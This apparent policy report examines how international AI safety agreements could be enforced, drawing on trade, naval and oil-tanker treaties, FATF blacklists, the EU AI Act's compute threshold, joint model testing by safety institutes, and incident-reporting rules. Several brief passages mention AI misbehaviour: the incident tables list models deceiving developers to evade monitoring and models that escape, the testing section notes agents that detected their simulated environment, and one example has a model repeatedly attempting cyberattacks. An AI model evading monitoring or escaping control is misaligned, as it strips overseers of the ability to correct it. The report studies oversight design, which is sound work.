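Downs and colleagues use a model of a trade agreement to show why harder promises need more enforcement. Two countries start with high tariffs and agree to lower them. Each would gain by secretly raising its tariffs while the other kept its low. As the agreed cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a while. In their example, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to abandon the agreement forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

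The second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so it was easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Both navies could have built smaller ships.

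In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they took on harder obligations. Under the old rules, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

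Oil tankers are probably their most useful case for AI. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit, and it was hard to catch them. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would no longer wash oil into the sea with it. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but nearly every owner who had to install them did so. Port officials could check a ship's certificate and detain or turn away a ship without one. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. The management school also counts this case as a success, because the new rule was clear and easy to check. Governments introduced easier checks and stronger penalties together, so their effects can't be separated.

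Downs and colleagues also challenge the reputation of the Montreal Protocol, citing research suggesting that companies were already willing to make the cuts it first required. This criticism is fair for the original limits, but governments later replaced them with a complete phase-out. The treaty also had trade restrictions from the start, so it is a poor example of cooperation without enforcement.

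They chose their cases as counterexamples to the management school, not as a representative sample. They also acknowledge exceptions. Around the end of the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces with no provision for penalties. They suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this. They also say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But negotiators can write penalties into a treaty, which they can't do with political or technological change.

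### When cheating pays

A government that weighs costs and benefits will comply if

> chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

If cheating is worth 10 to a government and the penalty is 30, the chance of detection must be at least one in three to deter it. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty must be at least 100.

This assumes that a penalty always follows detection. If other governments impose it only half the time, the chance of detection has to be two in three. Governments often hesitate to penalize violations. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, according to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

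The penalty has to match what a country gains by cheating, which may be quite different from the harm it causes or from what seems fair. If one country skips two months of safety tests and its rival then skips two months as well, the first country may still be ahead, even though the punishment looks proportionate.

A decisive lead in AI could be worth far more than any penalty. If cheating is worth 100 and the penalty is 30, even certain detection won't deter it, provided that the cheat keeps what it gained. Detection can do more if it comes early enough to stop the project, because the cheat then pays the penalty and gets nothing. With the penalty fixed at 30, the required chances are:

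| Value of cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Detection needed if discovery removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 25% |
| 25 | 83% | 45% |
| 100 | Even 100% is not enough | 77% |

The last column supports part of the management school's case. Chayes and Chayes argued in other work that a high chance of discovery reduces the expected benefit of a violation even without sanctions. For AI, this depends heavily on how quickly inspectors find the violation. Suppose every month of secret work gives a country a lead worth 5, inspectors always find the project eventually, and the penalty is again 30. A project found after four months has gained only 20, so it was not worth starting, but one found after a year has gained 60, which is more than the penalty.

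A country with a decisive lead might also be strong enough to ignore the penalty. The other countries could then no longer carry out their threat, and a government planning to cheat could foresee this.

Very severe penalties may not make up for weak detection. Most alarms may be false, so the penalties would often fall on countries that had complied, and honest governments would have less reason to join. Severe penalties therefore need better evidence than weak detection can provide.

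The formula is crude, because leaders don't know these numbers and may care about things it leaves out. Some would refuse to cheat even if it would benefit them, and others might cheat when it wouldn't, because they feared a rival had already started.

### Criticism as a penalty

Supporters of pledge and review hope that criticism can partly replace sanctions. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this on American adults. In their main experiment, run in 2018, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then passed no new laws, passed laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or kept its promise in full. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed. All participants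 then said whether they approved of the government's actions.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its promise in full was only 9 percentage points more popular than one that did a fifth of what it had promised. If foreign countries criticised a government only when it fell short, the gap would be about 30 points.

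Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. It made little difference whether the critics were American allies. Governments that apologised and promised to do more reduced the loss from 22 points to 8, while those that told other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16.

Many people who work on climate agreements also think criticism can influence governments. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts. In it, 77% supported using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected a substantial effect.

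The experiment measured people's opinions of an imaginary policy minutes after they read about it. Real voters might never hear the criticism, and they judge a president on many other things. Tingley and Tomz did not test whether criticism would work in an autocracy such as China, where leaders don't need to win elections.

AI also lacks the clear figures that made the criticism persuasive. Participants knew that the government had promised 25% and that experts agreed its laws would deliver 5%. Nobody can currently tell American voters that their government has done a fifth of the safety testing it promised. A government accused of weak testing could say, perhaps correctly, that its critics hadn't seen the classified results.

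### How a non-binding list changed banking laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does more than criticize countries that break its rules, even though the rules have no legal force. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created it to fight money laundering, the practice of disguising the origin of criminal profits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also began to fight the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members, but many more countries have promised through regional bodies to follow its standards, which they had no part in writing.

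In the terms used for AI agreements, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a mixed design. The standards are common, national regulators apply them to banks, and teams of foreign officials evaluate each country. The evaluators grade both the country's laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF puts it on a public list, usually the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, or a separate blacklist in the worst cases. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) points out that FATF has no sanctions of its own, and that its lists let the United States avoid the political damage of coercing countries directly.

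The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks impose the penalty. Banks must check risky customers more carefully, and regulators fine those that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for failures over money laundering and sanctions. Banks use the list to judge which countries are risky. Customers in a listed country may then face delays and higher costs, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. The country's own banks start asking the government for stricter regulation so that the country can get off the list.

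In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, the year before FATF began its current listing system, and that more than 100 did six years later. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks changed little after FATF first listed the country, but fell sharply when FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Companies that handled money sent home by Filipinos abroad became important supporters of reform.

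Researchers disagree about whether FATF's lists affect bank lending to the countries on them. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether market pressure explains compliance. The original estimate, a 14% fall in bank lending, covered only ten countries because of missing data. With 135 countries, the fall was about 2%, which could have been chance. Banks can also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may not need FATF's opinion of a whole country. If this is right, governments changed their laws partly because they believed the list would hurt them, even though it had little effect on lending.

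A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found clearer damage. It used more frequent data and looked for sudden changes on the dates when FATF published its decisions. It estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 1.3–2.6% of its quarterly GDP, and that the country recovers only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. The damage was concentrated in developing and emerging economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. This pattern fits Morse's explanation, though the estimated size of the effect depends on the method.

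Critics' more basic objection is that countries pass laws to get off the list and then don't enforce them. In a 2022 review of its own results, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022). But the 120 countries assessed had largely treated the changes as a box-ticking exercise, according to a summary of the same review on JD Supra. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their results show pressure on countries to comply, not a reduction in money laundering. FATF began a new round of evaluations in late 2025 that gives more weight to whether a country's system works in practice.

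Governments could satisfy an AI agreement in the same superficial way, by passing a testing law and opening an institute that never rejects a model. To notice this, evaluators would need to look at individual cases, such as what a developer had to change after its model failed a test.

### Penalties for AI

An AI agreement could use several penalties, but few countries are in a position to impose them on either of the two leading powers:

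| Penalty | Who could impose it on China | Who could impose it on the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips or the machines that make them | The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Taiwan and the Netherlands, in theory | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Closing markets to AI products | The United States, the EU and other large markets | The EU, China and other large markets | Little effect on models built for internal or military use |
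| Ending shared tests and information | Any country that shares them | Any country that shares them | Everyone may become less safe |
| Suspending one's own compliance | The United States | China | The race resumes |

Chips are the most obvious source of pressure because few companies can make the best ones, but the United States already restricts their sale to China and can't threaten to withhold chips that China is unable to buy. To use chips as a penalty for cheating, it would have to sell China more of them while China complied and be ready to stop. Sheehan wants to keep chip controls out of safety talks, while Dodge and Hochberg want to use them to hold China back whatever it does on safety. Under either approach, chip sales could not reward compliance. A chip embargo also works slowly, so a government with a large stockpile could finish a forbidden training run before the shortage affected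 it.

Hardly anyone could do the same to the United States. Taiwan makes the most advanced American chips but depends on the United States for military support, and the Netherlands is an ally. China has other means of pressure. It processes most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted exports of several of them during its 2025 trade dispute with Washington. It could threaten new restrictions over AI, but imposing them would reduce its sales and encourage other countries to find new suppliers.

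The EU could exclude American models that failed its safety rules. American developers would then lose many customers, so they might change how they test the products they sell. Losing those customers would matter less to a government that believed its companies were about to gain a decisive lead. European businesses would lose tools they relied on, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs. Trager and colleagues propose making trade bans a condition of certification, which would help governments act together but wouldn't reduce what the bans cost them.

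Losing access to shared tests would be a mild penalty for the United States or China, since either could develop its own. Some information should probably never be withheld as a penalty. If the United States stopped warning China about dangerous incidents because China had broken a testing rule, an escaped model could do more damage in both countries.

The remaining incentive to comply is each power's threat to stop complying if the other does, which is the punishment in Downs and colleagues' trade model. This threat would work well for an agreement to delay new model releases by two months. If a Chinese company released its model early, everyone would know, and American companies could release theirs the next day, so the Chinese company would gain very little. The threat would work less well against a secret training run discovered a year later, because the United States couldn't recover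 the lost year by starting its own.

Penalties would be more effective against countries other than the United States and China. If a developer moved to a small country with weak rules and rented a data centre there, those two could refuse to supply that country with chips, and a public list like FATF's could warn cloud companies, insurers and investors to be careful. Most countries depend on foreign technology much as the Philippines depended on foreign banks. A list could therefore discourage developers from moving to escape stricter rules, even if it had almost no effect on the United States or China. But it would also let the strongest countries punish others for failures they tolerated at home, so it would be hard to defend as fair.

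Many of those other countries would need help before penalties made sense. Cutting off a government's chips won't help it comply if it has no one who can test a frontier model. The Montreal Protocol's procedure, which starts with a plan and assistance and can end with the loss of trading rights, suits such cases better than immediate punishment. The procedure also helps distinguish governments that are unable to comply from those that are unwilling, since a government that refuses both money and experts gives others reason to suspect it is unwilling.

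### Legal force and leverage

Past agreements suggest that leverage matters more than legal form when governments have much to gain by cheating. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the protocol's binding penalty could apply, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme despite a binding treaty that prohibited it. The Financial Action Task Force's standards are not legally binding, yet governments around the world rewrote their laws to meet them.

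Legal force can still help. Officials and courts may take a binding rule more seriously, and a treaty can authorise penalties in advance so that governments don't have to negotiate them after each breach. But Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts to enforce the treaty more strictly than Chinese ones, which would make this help uneven.

A commitment may not have to be binding to affect public opinion either. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), which reports another set of American survey experiments, found much more support for emissions controls when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its target was voluntary. Voters and legislators could similarly demand that a government keep a clear political promise on AI, provided they could find out whether it had.

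FATF's experience doesn't transfer easily to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Its lists put pressure on governments because the United States and Europe dominate international banking and most listed countries need access to it. No group of countries has comparable power over both the United States and China. An agreement between those two will have to rely mainly on what each can do to the other, and on obligations that offer little reward for cheating.

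Negotiators can influence that reward through their choice of rule, as the tanker negotiators did. A ban on secret training above a certain size resembles the old limit on oil discharges, because inspectors have to catch the act. A rule that every large data centre must carry sealed monitoring equipment is closer to the ballast tank requirement. Inspectors could check for the equipment at any time, and chipmakers could refuse to supply a site without it. The rule would be weakest against a government that made its own chips and hid the data centre, because the site would not be exposed to foreign enforcement as a tanker is when it enters a foreign port.

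## Whether common rules can be written while testing methods are changing

A rule about testing models may be out of date before every party has ratified it, unlike a rule about monitoring equipment, which can stay the same for years. Supporters of national design therefore warn that common rules would lock in today's mistakes. Supporters of common rules reply that nobody can compare two governments' pledges without shared measures. Some evidence on both claims now comes from the European Union, which has written the most detailed common AI rules for a group of countries, and from government testing institutes, which have tried to run the same tests on the same models.

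### What the European Union could change quickly

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

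The Act leaves most of the detail to other documents. For general-purpose models the main one is a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts. It was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July. Official guidelines followed on 18 July, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. The developers' duties began only two weeks later.

Enforcement started on schedule a year later, on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU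 AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Code avoids going out of date partly by being general. It requires developers to set criteria for how much risk they will accept, but doesn't set the level for them. It also requires them to decide who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who provides independent assurance. But general wording needs interpreting. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the EU published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of what the commitment to assign these responsibilities means and what companies should do first.

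The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend on technical standards that set out how companies can comply. Those standards were late, so in July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which moved the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules now start in August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay, that the standards were missing and that member states had been slow to set up their own authorities.

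| What needed updating | How the EU could update it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates for high-risk systems | New legislation | Postponed six days before most of the rules were due to apply |
| Prohibited uses of AI | New legislation | The same law banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Guidance for general-purpose models | Code of Practice | Two months late, but ready before the duties began |
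| Standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | Not ready in time |
| The 10^25 FLOP threshold | A Commission decision, unless Parliament or the member states object | Unchanged |

The Omnibus went through the Commission, Parliament and the member states in about eight months, so the slowest procedure on paper was one of the fastest in practice. Meanwhile, nobody used the shortcut that lawmakers had created for changing the threshold. Legislators had a deadline because the high-risk rules would otherwise have taken effect without the standards. The Commission had no similar deadline for the threshold, since the old number stayed in place if it did nothing.

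By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold, which that article dates to 2023, was still in force in September.

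A new threshold changes which companies have to comply, even if it looks like a technical correction. If a treaty set the threshold, the American and Chinese governments would notice which of their developers each proposed change would help and which it would hurt.

The EU's experience also suggests that easily updated documents tend to carry less legal weight. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have complied. The Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and gives no such presumption to companies that follow them. The experts could write the Code in under a year partly because it carried less legal weight.

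### Why a compute threshold ages

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is going out of date in two ways. Developers spend more on computation each year, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Algorithms are also improving. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's researchers cite, a dangerous ability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 would have taken only about 3.7 × 10^23 by mid-2026, far below the threshold.

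A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise the compute threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it and would soon be examining hundreds of models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to move the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, which would help with the first aim but hinder the second. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

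Computation at the time of use weakens the link further. A model can generate more reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack on 5% of its attempts, and the attacker can easily check whether an attack works. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The training run is the same size, but the model is much more dangerous when an attacker can pay for the extra attempts.

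*Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability, while a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length needs only 10^24. The first model would be well above the EU's threshold and the second well below it. None of the threshold laws the paper compares imposes obligations based on computation during use. A rule that did so would be hard to write, because a customer unknown to the developer may decide how much computation to use.

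Even a threshold used only as a first filter needs revising. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly and cites the Commission's power as an example. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, which deals more directly with the problem. But officials can use this power only if they know what the model can do, so they need tests that other governments and the developer will accept.

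### When institutes test the same model

Government institutes have been working on such tests since November 2024, when ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it has published three joint exercises.

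In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public question sets. One had school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The scores, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published them, were:

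| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after checking | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The mathematics scores initially differed by more than six points. When the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text. After they fixed this, the gap shrank to less than two points. If Singapore had tested alone, it might have published 89.9% in good faith.

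The nine-point gap in reading scores had another cause, and nobody had made a mistake. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. If a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, this model would have needed them under the American test but not under the other two.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. Three competent institutes reported different numbers for one model on simple public tests, which supports the case for common measures. But a treaty written that month might have prescribed those tests, and the institutes thought at least two of them were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. The institutes also learned most from comparing methods they had chosen separately, much as supporters of experimentalist governance would hope.

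The second exercise covered ten languages. Singapore tested two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

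The third, in July 2025, tested agents that used software tools, and grading was harder still. The testers disagreed about whether an agent had behaved safely when it sent someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Each model attempted only 156 tasks in each language, so a two-point difference in its score came from about three tasks. Some agents also detected that the environment was simulated.

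In the cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise, the testers varied the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. One of the two models got worse at high temperatures and the other hardly changed. The full report says the model that got worse was Model E, but the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says it was Model F. This is probably a slip, but a regulator who relied on the summary would have chosen the wrong settings for both models.

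These exercises are weaker evidence about differences between countries than the list of participants suggests. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in every language, and only Australia and Japan repeated any of them independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did and found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any exercise. It also found that the automatic grading of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya wrote tasks about fraud for the exercise that tested agents, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading tools. A common test can therefore work badly for countries that had little say in how it was built. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise later than July 2025.

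The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, twenty months after the network began. The guidance covers existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, how a model tends to behave, whether a model helps people do things they couldn't otherwise do, and how to interpret results. A safety agreement would most need to cover these subjects. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

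Under the guidance, testers should always grade answers in the same way but may need to prompt each model differently to see the best it can do. A treaty that fixed every prompt would make scores comparable but underestimate some models. If the treaty fixed only the grading and required testers to record how hard they had tried to get the best from each model, another government could see why the American reading score was higher and repeat the test with the American prompts.

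After meeting in December 2025, the members supported transparent, repeatable evaluations, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports no consensus on how flexible a report template should be.

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

Incident reporting should be easier to standardise than testing, because a report describes something that has already happened, but reporting deadlines already differ between jurisdictions. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

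The different deadlines are a nuisance for companies, but a company can meet the shortest and send everyone the same report. The differences matter more to governments. If New York learned of an escaped model on the third day and California on the fifteenth, California would have twelve fewer days to warn hospitals or power companies. A very short deadline also has a drawback, since early reports contain more guesses and false alarms.

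The definitions differ in ways that are harder to fix. California's covers four kinds of event: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's legislators amended their law to follow California's closely. The EU's definition is based on the harm, whatever its cause, and includes damage to health, property, the environment and fundamental rights.

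| Incident | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Report, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Report only if one of the listed harms follows |
| One person dies after following a model's medical advice | Usually no report | Report within 10 days |
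| A criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid for a day, and nobody is hurt | Report only if the damage counts as catastrophic | Report within 2 days |

Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in a year that at least one of these laws covers. Twelve meet only the European definition, three meet only the Californian one, and five meet both. A shared database limited to incidents that meet both definitions would contain five and omit the other 15. If governments entered every incident reported to them, the database would show 17 incidents in Europe and 8 in California. A reader might conclude that the developer was more careless in Europe, though the models and the events were the same.

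Researchers could correct for this if they had the facts of each case, but they may not get them. California will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, which can't be sorted into European categories. The database would also leave out near misses, which are often the best warning of a later accident. For example, American regulators might never hear of a stolen model that nobody has used yet.

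Governments could keep their own definitions of a reportable incident if they used the same reporting form. The form would record which model was involved, when the developer noticed, what the model did, who was harmed and which safeguards failed. Each regulator could then decide whether its law required a report. But a developer fills in the form only when a law requires it, so at least one participating government would need to define incidents broadly and be willing to share the reports it received. European guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems was still being prepared when the Council of the EU described the Omnibus, so officials had a chance to design a compatible form before companies built their reporting systems around different ones.

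### Slow institutions and quick annexes

The best-known case against giving one central institution responsibility for AI rules is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020). They argue that such an institution would be slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments.

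Cihon and colleagues also think that a central institution could be brittle. Companies would have only one body to lobby. If it became ineffective, it might block a better alternative, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. With several smaller institutions, all of them would have to fail at once for the whole system to fail. But they acknowledge that powerful countries can also dominate a scattered system, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. The paper also sees advantages in a central body, including more influence over governments and less duplicated work.

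The testing network's record is a reason to doubt that small, informal groups are much quicker. It has ten members, no treaty and no power over anyone, yet it took twenty months to agree on guidance for the simplest kind of test. Some of the delay comes from the science, which would slow any institution.

Supporters of common rules reply that governments can update a treaty without renegotiating it. They can put the duty to test in the main text and the list of tests in an annex that a technical body revises. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments worked in a similar way. Cihon and colleagues largely accept this. They write that brittleness depends on design, and suggest regular renegotiation, adding new parts over time, rules based on principles, and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless governments renew it.

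The power to update a rule does not ensure that anyone will use it. The European Commission could change the EU's threshold, and it had expert support and the backing of large member states, but it left the threshold unchanged for more than a year. Negotiators therefore also have to decide what happens if nobody acts. They could have the technical body propose a new threshold every year, which would take effect after three months unless a large majority objected. A sunset clause, under which the old rule expires, would put more pressure on governments, but if they failed to agree, a dangerous model might not have to be tested at all. It would be safer to keep the old test in force and penalize delay, for example with a temporary ban on releases above the old limit, so that everyone had a reason to agree on a new one.

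The United States and China might find it easier to accept being outvoted on how to grade a test than on the score at which a developer must stop.

Frequent updates also make it harder to see whether models are getting safer. If the test changes every six months, a government can't tell whether this year's lower score means a safer model or a harder test. Testers can keep the results comparable by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, though this costs more. They would need access to the older models, so developers would have to keep them available after customers had moved on.
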